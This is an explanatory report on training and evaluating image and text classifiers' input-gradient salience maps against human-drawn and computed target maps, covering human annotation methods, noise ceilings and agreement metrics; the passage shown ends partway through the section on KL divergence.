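# Measuring the interpretability of model gradients against human-drawn and computed target salience maps

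## What does it mean to train a model's gradients towards a target map?

An image classifier turns a picture's pixel values into one number per class and predicts the class with the highest number. The input gradient is the derivative of one of the model's outputs with respect to each input value. It measures how quickly the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Researchers often draw the gradient as a picture called a salience map, in which bright spots mark the pixels with the most influence. Text classifiers also have salience maps, with a number for each word.

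Some methods train the model so that its salience map resembles a second map, called the target map. A radiologist may draw the target map by outlining a lung, or researchers may take it from another network or compute it from the data. Papers then report an agreement score for how closely the two maps match, and often present it as a measure of interpretability.

### The gradient of a small model

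Take a linear model with four inputs:

S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 1

Its input gradient is the list of weights, (3, −2, 0, 0.5), which is the same for every input. For the input (1, 2, 5, 4), the score S is 2. Adding 0.1 to x₁ raises the score to 2.3, and adding 0.1 to x₂ lowers it to 1.8. Changing x₃ does not change the score, even though x₃ is the largest of the four numbers.

Sensitivity differs from contribution. In this example, x₂ takes 4 points off the score and x₁ adds 3, yet x₁ has the larger gradient. Some methods multiply each gradient value by its input to get the contributions. But as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*, a pixel with value 0 can then never appear on the map. If 0 encodes black, a black ball on a white background won't show up, however much the model depends on it.

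In a deep network, the gradient changes from input to input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justified using it on the grounds that, close to a given image, the class score behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient at that image. Further away, the approximation can fail badly. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with 0. For every x above 1, the function is saturated, with an output of 1 and a gradient of 0. Lowering x from 3 to 0 would still change the output from 1 to 0, so the gradient at x = 3 fails to show that the output depends on x.

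### From gradient to salience map

Two papers can show different pictures of "the gradient" for the same network and image, because turning the derivative into a map involves several choices.

One choice is which output to differentiate. The raw class scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the linear model above decides between two classes and the other class has a constant logit of 0. At S = 2, the probability is 0.88 and its gradient is about (0.32, −0.21, 0, 0.05). At S = 5, the probability is 0.993 and its gradient is only about (0.02, −0.013, 0, 0.003), while the logit's gradient is the same at both inputs. A gradient map of the probability is therefore close to zero where the model is most confident. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) observed this in small networks in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Probability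 gradients were sharpest near the boundary between classes, and gradients of the log-probability were more even within each class's region.

Another option is the gradient of the loss, the error that training minimises. In the two-class example, this gradient has the opposite sign because it points towards changes that make the model more wrong. With many classes, it can differ by more than its sign. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) show in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* that the gradient of each probability combines the gradients of all the logits.

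Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of the gradients, which keeps the strength of each influence but drops its sign. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but that positive values were informative on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the strokes are always white. Their explanation is that the sign depends on context in photographs, since a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones.

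A colour image also has three gradient values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude. Another option is to sum the three values, but the result depends on whether you take their absolute values before or after summing. For example, +4, −4 and 0 add up to 8 if you take absolute values first and to 0 if you take them afterwards.

Even after all this, raw gradients tend to look like static. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by a step too small for a person to notice and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The derivatives fluctuated strongly while the classification stayed correct. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input:

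SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ gradient(x + noiseᵢ)

The sum runs over n random samples of Gaussian noise. They found that noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well on photographs, with little visible gain beyond 50 samples. (On the linear model SmoothGrad changes nothing, because the gradient is the same everywhere.)

A smoother map may not be a more accurate one. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with, and they acknowledged that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that smoothing away gradients in the background may hide that the model is quite sensitive to it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that some of the noisy copies fall outside the range of valid inputs and introduce noise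 of their own.

### The training loss

Methods that train towards a target map share a general form:

total loss = classification loss + λ × mismatch(input gradient, target map)

The weight λ sets the trade-off between classification error and a better match. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) uses this form for text classifiers. The target is the set of words that someone marked as justifying a label, and the mismatch can be as simple as the mean absolute error. The model needs the marked words only during training.

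For the linear model, suppose the target is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the mismatch is the sum of squared differences. The weights (3, −2, 0, 0.5) start with a mismatch of 4 + 4 + 0 + 0.25 = 8.25. A large λ pulls them close to (1, 0, 0, 0) whether or not x₁ predicts the class, and a small λ leaves them near the values that fit the data. The gradient of a linear model consists of its weights, so changing the gradient changes the whole model except the constant. Changing a deep network's gradients doesn't guarantee a corresponding change in the whole model, because the mismatch term acts on gradients at the training inputs, and each gradient describes only the effect of very small changes around its input.

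Ross and colleagues constrained only the gradients of irrelevant inputs. An annotator marks the inputs that should be irrelevant, and the loss penalises the squared gradient there. They preferred this to enlarging the relevant gradients because even a relevant input should have a small gradient far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it ought to be. They argued that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining the explanations should bring the behaviour into line with expert knowledge. Noack and colleagues instead supplied a whole target map. Their loss rewards gradients that point in the same direction as the target and penalises large gradients.

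Training of this kind needs derivatives of derivatives. An optimiser ordinarily computes how the loss changes with each weight. When the loss contains a derivative with respect to the input, the optimiser must also compute how that derivative changes with each weight. In a network with a single unit, S = v × ReLU(wx), the input gradient is vw wherever wx is positive, and the derivative of vw with respect to w is v. For a full network, software runs one backward pass from the output to the input, computes the mismatch between the input gradient and the target map, and then runs a second backward pass through that whole calculation to the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez trace the technique to Drucker and Le Cun, who introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation". Drucker and Le Cun penalised the overall size of the loss gradient, which amounts to a target map of zeros.

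### Adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small, often imperceptible change to an input that causes a model to make a mistake. The simplest method moves every input value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. In the linear model, steps of 0.1 against the class lower the score by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.55, and in an image with thousands of pixels such steps add up. Adversarial training adds these altered inputs to the training set with their correct labels. A model that keeps most of its accuracy under attack is called robust. Several groups noticed that robust models have cleaner-looking gradients, which some researchers call perceptually aligned, though Noack and colleagues note that the evidence for this was mostly qualitative. One hypothesis is that a robust model must rely on features that small perturbations don't change, as human vision does. Because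 of this observation, robust models also became a source of target maps.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

Calling a gradient "interpretable" can mean different things. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language processing, distinguish two properties that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for a salience map means how closely it resembles what people would draw or accept. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, so a faithful map correctly describes what the output depends on. They treat usefulness separately, as how much an explanation improves people's performance at some task, such as predicting the model's output.

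Chest X-rays provide an example of plausibility diverging from the other two. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on images from different hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images were positive, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. They trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two. One of its strongest cues was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

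Zech and colleagues did not show that a pneumonia network used the token, but it is easy to write down a model that does:

S = 0.2 × lung + 4 × f(marker)

Here f is the saturating function from before, and the marker input is 3 when a hospital's token is present and 0 when it is absent. On an image with the token, the gradient is 0.2 for the lung and 0 for the marker, so the salience map highlights only the lung. Yet removing the token would lower the score by 4 points, while changing the lung input by one unit would change the score by only 0.2.

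A radiologist would find this map entirely plausible, and every number on it is a correct derivative, but it is badly wrong about what the diagnosis depends on. It is also little help in predicting the model's output. A doctor who trusted it would expect a low score for a patient with clear lungs, but the model would give a high one if the token were in the picture. A map with a single bright spot on the token would be far more useful, though it would look absurd to the same doctor.

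A map that covers the right area can also fail to show that a model relies on hospital cues. Zech and colleagues divided the NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A hospital cue can therefore lie inside the outline of the lungs.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and perform better, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude both user performance and human judgement of the explanations. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful,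 because they would have to understand the model well enough not to need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also conclude that people cannot supply training examples of faithful explanations. A human-drawn target map records what a person considers relevant, so training towards it is training for plausibility. Their example is a text generator that learns to imitate human explanations, with no guarantee of faithfulness. The problem is somewhat smaller for gradients, which cannot be made up independently of the model, but the marker model shows how much room for error remains. Jacovi and Goldberg also call for degrees of faithfulness instead of yes-or-no verdicts. This suits gradients because a map can be accurate for small changes to an input and misleading for large ones.

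### Scoring a model on its own training target

If a network trained only on labels has gradients that overlap with radiologists' outlines, the overlap is a finding about the network, because nothing in its training pushed the gradients towards the outlines. Once the loss penalises the mismatch, the same overlap is what a working optimiser should produce. In the linear example, a large enough λ brings the weights to (1, 0, 0, 0) and the agreement to its maximum, even if x₁ is pure noise and the model classifies no better than chance. Measuring agreement on new images can show that the match carries over to them, but it gives no independent evidence that the model has become interpretable.

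The general version of the problem is Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in 1975 after monetary measures broke down when central banks adopted them as targets. Replacing one automatic score with another does not solve the problem. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) examined two common scores, one that tests highlighted words by deleting them and one that tests them by deleting everything else. They could raise both scores dramatically without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs.

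In medical images, closer agreement between a model's gradients and a target map has not always meant better performance on new data. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) describes a pneumonia task in which the angle of the X-ray correlated with the disease during training and the correlation was reversed at test time. An ordinary network relied on the angle and scored an AUC of 0.20. GradMask, a method that penalises gradients outside expert-drawn boxes, raised the overlap between gradient and box from 0.10 to 0.17, the highest of the six approaches compared, but its AUC was 0.49, about the level of chance. A method that constrained the network's internal activations instead reached an AUC of 0.68 with an overlap of 0.08. On another task, detecting enlarged hearts, both methods improved overlap and AUC together.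 Viviano and colleagues caution that their samples were small and the shifts between training and test data large. They suggest that misleading cues inside the boxes, where GradMask does not penalise gradients, could explain the mismatch between overlap and AUC.

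## What do human-drawn maps record, and how well do people agree on them?

Researchers use the term "human maps" for annotations that record different things. For example, a radiologist might outline a diseased lung, while a game player might paint the parts of a photograph that make the animal in it recognizable. A model can match one kind of map but not the other.

### One photograph, several instructions

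Take an invented photograph of a zebra at a waterhole, with a photographer's watermark in the corner.

| Target map | Instruction | What people would probably mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box | Draw a rectangle around the zebra | The zebra, plus the grass between its legs |
| Outline | Trace the zebra's edge | The whole animal |
| Recognition map | Paint the parts most informative for recognising a zebra | The head and some stripes |
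| Gaze map | Look at the picture for a few seconds | The head, and whatever else draws the eye |
| Ignore mask | Mark anything that should not affect the answer | The watermark |

Boxes and outlines record where an object is, so they give a zebra's hoof the same value as its stripes, although few people need the hoof to recognise the animal. Vaguer instructions let annotators decide what to mark. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the regions of a painting that they thought relevant to a label such as "Virgin Mary". One person could reasonably mark the whole figure and another only the halo.

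An ignore mask marks only the pixels the annotator rules out, and the unmarked pixels may or may not matter. Ross and colleagues trained with such masks. GradMask makes a stronger assumption by treating everything outside the experts' boxes as irrelevant. An expert who draws a box around a disease has not necessarily judged the rest of the scan irrelevant.

For text, annotators highlight the words that justify a label. Suppose a review reads "superb cast, superb music, superb script". Asked to mark enough words to justify "positive", one person may highlight the first "superb" and another the last. Their maps do not overlap, though they agree about the review. They would produce the same map if asked to mark every relevant word.

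Eye trackers record fixations, the points where the gaze rests, and software blurs these into a heat map. Free datasets are scarce because the equipment is expensive, according to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026). SALICON, a popular substitute, records people's mouse movements while they explore an image with no set task.

Gaze also depends on what the viewer is trying to do. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses two datasets that share the same images. Ten people searched each image for an object such as a clock or a sink, and ten others studied the images for a memory test. Half the search images lacked the target, but the target always suited the scene. A gaze map of a kitchen with no sink can therefore have bright spots where people expected one.

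The instructions given to viewers can also differ from how researchers later use the map. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) recorded the gaze of ten students as they viewed 33 scenes, some containing hazards. The students expected to choose the pictures they liked most and least. They were not asked to look for hazards, though their gaze may well have landed on some.

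### Clicktionary and ClickMe

*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt et al., 2017) introduced Clicktionary, a two-player game in which a teacher sees a photograph and a student sees a blank screen. Once the teacher clicks, small square patches of the photograph, called bubbles, are revealed to the student under the teacher's cursor until the student types the object's name or skips the image. Pairs compete to use as few bubbles as possible, and the final map averages the bubbles over all pairs.

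The student starts with nothing, so the revealed parts were enough for them to recognise the object, though some may have been unnecessary. Each bubble has to be close to the previous one, so a teacher who moves from a zebra's head to its tail also paints a path along its back.

Finding two players at the same time limited Clicktionary to a few hundred images. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning What and Where to Attend*, replaced the student with a neural network. A round of their game, ClickMe, goes like this:

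1. The player sees an ImageNet photograph with its category written above it, and paints the parts most informative for recognising that category.
2. After the first click, the cursor leaves bubbles of 14 × 14 pixels wherever it goes until the round ends.
3. The network sees only the painted parts, with each bubble enlarged to 21 × 21 pixels to keep the game fast.
4. The round ends when the network's five best guesses include the right category, or after seven seconds.
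5. The player scores points for the time left, or nothing if the network fails. The top scorers in regular contests won gift cards.

Over about eight months in 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, or about 2.4 maps per image.

Linsley and colleagues argue that players did not learn to tailor their strokes to the network. Players could not see how their strokes reached the network, and the 200 most active players succeeded in 53.64% of the first half of their rounds and 53.61% of the second. The ClickMe and Clicktionary maps also correlated at 0.59 on ten images that appeared in both games.

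Some ClickMe maps may not show enough to recognise the object, because the network failed in about half the rounds (the paper reports 47% as the share of timeouts in one place and of successes in another) and the dataset includes the maps from those rounds. A separate experiment provides better evidence. In it, 120 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. They reached their best accuracy with 6% of the image's pixels visible when ClickMe maps determined which parts to reveal, but needed the full image when SALICON maps were used.

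The painted parts can be enough for a person to recognise an animal, but that doesn't show that people normally rely on them. ClickMe players have already read the answer above the picture, and they choose the parts they believe would help someone else. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling ClickMe "a direct measure of the visual evidence humans rely on". *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), a review that covers the game, describes the maps more carefully as highlighting features "people thought were important".

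### How closely players agree

Linsley and colleagues measured agreement by blurring two random players' maps of the same image and computing their rank correlation, which is 1 when both maps rank the pixels in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average over 10,000 images was 0.58, compared with 0.18 for two players' maps of different images.

The review calls the maps "highly consistent across individuals". The players agree far more than they would by chance, but 0.58 still leaves a lot of variation between two people's maps of the same photograph.

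Clicktionary's published figures look higher, at 0.88, 0.79 and 0.85 in three experiments. However, they compare the average map of one half of the participants with the average map of the other half, and averaging removes much of the individual variation. Suppose every person's map consists of a shared map plus independent noise. If two single maps correlate at r, the averages of two groups of k people correlate at

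k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.58 and k = 10, the formula gives 0.93, although no individual has become more consistent. It is exact only for ordinary correlation under these assumptions, but it shows why figures for groups and individuals cannot be compared directly.

Agreement within one task is also a poor guide to agreement across tasks. In the experiment where the two halves agreed at 0.85, Clicktionary maps correlated with SALICON maps of the same images at only 0.14. For the images from the other two experiments, Linsley and colleagues compared Clicktionary maps with maps from DeepGaze II, a model that predicts eye fixations, and found a correlation of 0.03. The Clicktionary maps were too consistent with each other for noise in them to explain correlations this low. The parts people choose for identifying an object are mostly different from the parts that attract their attention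 when they have no task. A paper that reports agreement with "human attention" therefore needs to name the task.

### The noise ceiling

If two people agree at only 0.58, it seems unfair to expect a model to reach 1. Researchers therefore often divide the model's score by the human one, which they call the noise ceiling. Suppose a model's salience maps correlate with ClickMe maps at 0.29:

0.29 / 0.58 = 50%

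This makes the model sound halfway to human. But a map that some player drew for a completely different photograph already scores 0.18, or 31% of the ceiling. Measured from that baseline, the model has covered much less of the distance:

(0.29 − 0.18) / (0.58 − 0.18) = 0.11 / 0.40 ≈ 28%

Both percentages are correct, but the second better indicates whether the model has found the important parts of this image. Linsley and colleagues report the first kind of ratio, although they use the random-pair baseline in their significance tests. They call the ratio the fraction of human map variability that a model explains, which is easy to misread as a share of variance. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, and 0.29 squared is only 0.08.

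A model can also score above this ceiling. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (Qiao, Dong and Xu, 2017) trained a network to predict which regions of a blurred photograph people had sharpened to answer a question about it. The network's maps correlated with people's maps at 0.668, compared with 0.623 between different people's maps.

The network could match a person's map more closely than another person's map does, because two people's maps both contain noise, while a network can learn the shared part and leave the noise out. Under the same assumptions as before, the shared map correlates with each person's map at the square root of r, which is 0.79 for the question-answering maps and 0.76 for ClickMe. The invented model's score of 0.29 is 38% of the ClickMe maximum.

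### Centre bias

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and people tend to look there. A map with one bright spot in the centre can therefore agree with human maps without containing any information about the image.

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected maps for question answering in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. They gave people a blurred photograph, a question about it and the correct answer, and asked them to sharpen as few regions as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. In an earlier version without the answer, people counting the players in a game might find two, stop looking and miss the third.

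The resulting maps contained most of the information needed to answer the questions. A second group answered 78.7% of them correctly from the sharpened images, compared with 80.0% from the originals. However, the blurred remainder still gave a rough idea of the scene, so the sharpened regions may not have been enough by themselves. Clicktionary avoids this problem by starting with a blank screen.

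Das and colleagues compared these maps with several others:

| Map | Rank correlation with human maps |
| --- | --- |
| Another person's map | 0.623 |
| Model of free viewing, which never sees the question | 0.497 |
| Plain spot in the centre | 0.458 |
| Best question-answering network | 0.264 |

The network's map came from its attention weights, which control how much it uses each region, and not from an input gradient, but the comparison is still relevant to gradients. The free-viewing model covers only about 24% of the distance from the centre spot's score to the human score, (0.497 − 0.458) / (0.623 − 0.458), although its raw score is 80% of the human score. The best question-answering network scores below the centre spot.

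To control for centre bias, Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the centre spot. The free-viewing model's correlation fell to −0.063 and the best question-answering network's fell to 0.114, so the network now scored higher. This suggests that the network does respond to the question to some extent. But the control is harsh, because it leaves only the images where people marked something away from the middle, and any map with a strong centre bias will score badly on those.

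ClickMe's baseline of 0.18 probably includes centre bias too, since maps of unrelated images can share little except general habits such as painting the middle. Gaze experiments can add to the bias by starting each trial with a dot in the centre, as the search dataset described above did. When Wang and Vallejo asked GPT-4o to predict where people would look, their prompt introduced the bias by telling it to favour the central area slightly. Its maps correlated with the average gaze map at 0.515, but without the score of a plain centre spot for comparison, it is hard to know how much of that came from understanding the scenes.

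### Radiologists as the benchmark

Experts draw the outlines on medical images, but experts disagree too. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) had two radiologists outline ten kinds of findings as a reference. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, and the researchers scored both this group and seven saliency methods against the reference. Their main score was the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover.

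The best method was Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradients at an internal layer of the network. On average, its overlap with the reference was 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists. It was 76.2% lower for lung lesions, which can be small, but 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. It was also higher for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

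In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), five radiologists drew ellipses around findings on the same X-rays. The overlap between their ellipses averaged about 0.37 for consolidation and 0.29 to 0.37 for atelectasis, compared with 0.75 for an enlarged heart. The heart has a visible edge, but consolidation often fades into the surrounding lung. Grad-CAM beat the benchmark on consolidation and atelectasis, both of which radiologists find hard to outline consistently. This makes the benchmark low, so beating it doesn't show that the network understands consolidation better than radiologists do. The link is only suggestive, since the two studies used different radiologists, images and drawing tools, and the overlap figures rest on 17 to 33 X-rays per finding.

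An outline can also be a poor guide to what a network needs. The network in Saporta and colleagues' study detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well (AUC 0.969), but its maps overlapped with the outlines by only 0.163. The network may have recognised a device from one end of a wire, or Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong area. Saporta and colleagues point out that we cannot tell from poor overlap whether the fault is in the model or the saliency method.

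The human score at least puts such numbers in context. *MedicalPatchNet*, a recent paper on a chest X-ray network, uses the same outlines and again reports the radiologists' score beside the models'.

### What averaging hides

Researchers often combine several people's maps into one, which reduces noise but also removes real differences between people. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may discard important information. When they split the Clicktionary pairs by how many bubbles each pair needed, the pairs that needed fewer produced visibly different maps, with sharper hot spots.

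In the worst case, the average map matches no individual's map. This happens if the zebra photograph is divided into ten equal areas and half the people mark only the head, while the other half mark only the tail. A model that marks just the head correlates at 1 with the first group and at −0.11 with the second, for an average of 0.44. A model that marks both areas correlates at 0.67 with everyone, although no person marked both. That score is also above the noise ceiling, because the average agreement between two people is about 0.44 in a large group.

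Medical studies can hide disagreement in the same way. In *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, two experienced radiologists and two trainees marked spinal fractures on 27 X-rays. An algorithm merged their markings into one "ground truth" mask per image. If three people mark one vertebra and the fourth marks its neighbour, the merged mask may not show the disagreement. Publishing the individual maps would let others check whether a model had missed the fracture or highlighted the same vertebra as the fourth reader.

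### What people cannot put on a map

People can only mark an area or leave it unmarked, so their maps lack the positive and negative values of a gradient. Stripes are evidence for "zebra" and against "horse", but someone asked to mark the important parts for either decision would mark the stripes both times, and the two maps would look the same. For the linear model from the first section, whose gradient was (3, −2, 0, 0.5), a person could mark x₂ as important but could not show that it lowers the score. Researchers can ask for evidence against a class separately, but they did not do so in the instructions described here.

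Maps also assign importance to each part separately, but parts often matter in combination. In the phrase "not bad", each word sounds negative on its own, but together they make mild praise. Highlighting both words does not show how they combine. Two parts can also carry the same information. If either of a cat's eyes is enough to recognise it, one eye must be visible, but it does not matter which. Das and colleagues had this problem when they tried to define the smallest region that people need. People can usually still answer correctly when random pixels are blacked out, so there is no single smallest set of pixels.

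People also cannot mark evidence that they don't know they are using. ClickMe players nearly always painted the faces of animals, even for snakes, whose faces are not prominent. We can't tell from the maps whether faces help people recognise snakes, or whether players think of the face as the important part of an animal but recognise snakes mostly by the coiled body and the surrounding grass.

Researchers can use reverse correlation, an older method from vision science, to look for such evidence without asking people to point to it. They alter an image at random over many trials and work out which alterations change a person's decision. This can reveal influences that the person would never report, but Linsley and colleagues note that it typically takes thousands of trials per person.

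*Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (2026) measures the importance of whole objects more cheaply. About ten people describe the original scene, about ten others describe a version with one object removed, and software measures how similar the two sets of descriptions are. If removing the object changes the descriptions a lot, the object was important to how people understood the scene. This tests an object's effect directly, much like deleting part of a model's input, but it measures only what people write down and cannot show which part of the object made the difference.

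## How is the agreement between two maps turned into a number?

The agreement scores in the previous section came from several formulas. A good score under one formula can equal a blank map's score under another.

### A six-pixel example

Suppose an image has six pixels in a row and a person marks the first two as important:

target t = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

gradient g = (0.6, −0.6, 0.3, 0, 0, 0.1)

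The model is equally sensitive to both marked pixels, but brightening the first raises the class score and brightening the second lowers it. The model also responds a little to two unmarked pixels. The table gives scores for three versions of this gradient. The last column gives the score of a map with no information, which is a flat map for most rows and a random choice of pixels for the overlap and the pointing game.

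| Measure | With signs | Negatives set to 0 | Absolute values | No information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.13 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | 0 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Squared distance (lower is better) | 2.82 | 1.26 | 0.42 | 1.33 at best |
| Overlap of the top two pixels | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Energy inside the marked region | undefined | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
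| Pointing game | hit | hit | hit | hit 1 time in 3 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.5 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | undefined | infinite | 0.29 | 1.10 |

### Cosine, Pearson and Spearman

Cosine similarity multiplies the maps pixel by pixel, adds up the products and divides by the length of each map:

cosine = Σ gᵢtᵢ / (√Σgᵢ² × √Σtᵢ²)

With signs, the numerator is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the score is 0. With absolute values, the numerator is 1.2 and the score is 1.2 / (0.906 × 1.414) = 0.94. Which score is fair depends on what a 1 in the target means. If it means "this pixel should raise the class score", the gradient has the wrong sign at one of the two pixels, and 0 is fair. If it only means "this pixel matters", the sign is irrelevant, and 0.94 is fair. Human-drawn maps have no signs, so a 1 in them usually means only that the pixel matters.

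The 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, since a completely flat map gets 0.58. A flat map's cosine with a yes/no target is the square root of the fraction of the image that the target covers, so a target that covers half the image gives a flat map a score of 0.71.

Pearson correlation avoids this by subtracting each map's mean before taking the cosine. A flat map becomes all zeros, and researchers conventionally score it as 0. The signed gradient scores −0.13 because its average over the marked pixels (0) is lower than its average over the unmarked ones (0.1). But Pearson correlation ignores overall brightness and contrast. The map (0.6, 0.6, 0.59, 0.59, 0.59, 0.59) has a correlation of exactly 1 with the target, although the model is almost as sensitive to the unmarked pixels as to the marked ones.

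Spearman correlation replaces the values with their ranks, giving tied pixels the average of their ranks, and then computes the Pearson correlation. The absolute gradient's ranks are (5.5, 5.5, 4, 1.5, 1.5, 3) and the target's are (5.5, 5.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5). The score is 0.85, even though every marked pixel outranks every unmarked one. It is below 1 only because the four unmarked pixels are all tied in the target but not all tied in the gradient.

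This penalty can be large on real images, where gradients have few exact ties. If a yes/no target covers a fraction p of a large image and the salience map has no ties, the highest possible Spearman correlation is about √(3p(1 − p)). For an outline covering 10% of the image, that is 0.52. A score of 0.45 would be close to the maximum for such outlines but well below the maximum for smooth target maps with few ties.

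### Scores for outlines

Intersection over union, the overlap score that Saporta and colleagues used, needs two regions, so the researcher first applies a threshold to the salience map:

overlap = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

Keeping the top two absolute values gives 2/2 = 1. Keeping everything above 0.2 adds the third pixel and gives 2/3, and keeping everything above 0.05 also adds the sixth and gives 2/4. The score changes with the threshold even though the gradient stays the same. It also doesn't depend on how far above the threshold a pixel's absolute value is.

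*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) proposes a measure that needs no threshold. Its benchmark uses computer-generated scenes and questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", so software can mark the relevant object exactly. The score is the share of the map's total value, often called its energy, that falls inside the marked region:

energy inside = (sum of values inside the region) / (sum of all values)

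The absolute gradient has an energy inside of 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. The nearly flat map that had a perfect Pearson correlation scores only 0.34, about the same as a flat map. However, energy inside doesn't measure how much of the region the map covers, so a map with one bright pixel inside the outline scores 1 if everything else is dark.

The score also depends on the size of the region. For questions that involve several objects, the same benchmark provides a series of masks. The smallest covers only the objects that the question singles out, and the largest covers every object in the scene. Each mask contains the one before it, so a map's score cannot fall as the mask grows.

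The pointing game, introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), uses only a map's brightest pixel. The map scores a hit if that pixel lies on an object of the named class, and the final score is the percentage of hits, averaged over classes. In the six-pixel example, every version of the gradient scores a hit, including the signed one with a cosine of 0.

The game is informative when it is scored over many images and compared with a baseline. On the test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5%, while input gradients scored between 76.0% and 79.3%, depending on the network. On a harder subset with smaller objects and at least one other class present, the centre baseline fell to 42.6% and the gradients scored between 56.8% and 61.4%. The tendency of objects to appear near the centre therefore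 accounts for much of a gradient score of 79% on the full set.

### Measures from eye-tracking research

Researchers who predict where people look were comparing maps before researchers who train gradients, and the measures from that earlier work are now common in both fields. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) analysed eight of these measures.

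AUC, the score from the pneumonia study, here measures how often a fixated pixel has a higher value than another pixel, with ties counting as half. In the signed example, the first marked pixel has a higher value than all four unmarked ones and the second has a higher value than none, so the AUC is 4/8 = 0.5. With absolute values, the AUC is 1. AUC uses only the order of the values, so the nearly flat map also scores 1. Bylinskii and colleagues found that false positives with low values have little effect on AUC, so faint values across the whole background lower a map's score only slightly.

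Ordinary AUC also rewards centre bias. A variant called shuffled AUC takes its comparison pixels from places where people looked in other images. A map that is just a spot in the centre then scores about 0.5, but a model also gets little credit for correctly predicting that people will look at the centre.

Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) subtracts the map's mean from each pixel's value, divides by the map's standard deviation and averages the results over the fixated pixels. For the absolute gradient, that is (0.6 − 0.267) / 0.256 = 1.30, so the marked pixels average 1.3 standard deviations above the map's mean. Bylinskii and colleagues describe NSS as a discrete approximation of Pearson correlation. It needs only the fixation points, so nobody has to choose how much to blur them.

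Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence treats both maps as probability distributions, after scaling each to add up to 1:

KL = Σ tᵢ × log(tᵢ / gᵢ)

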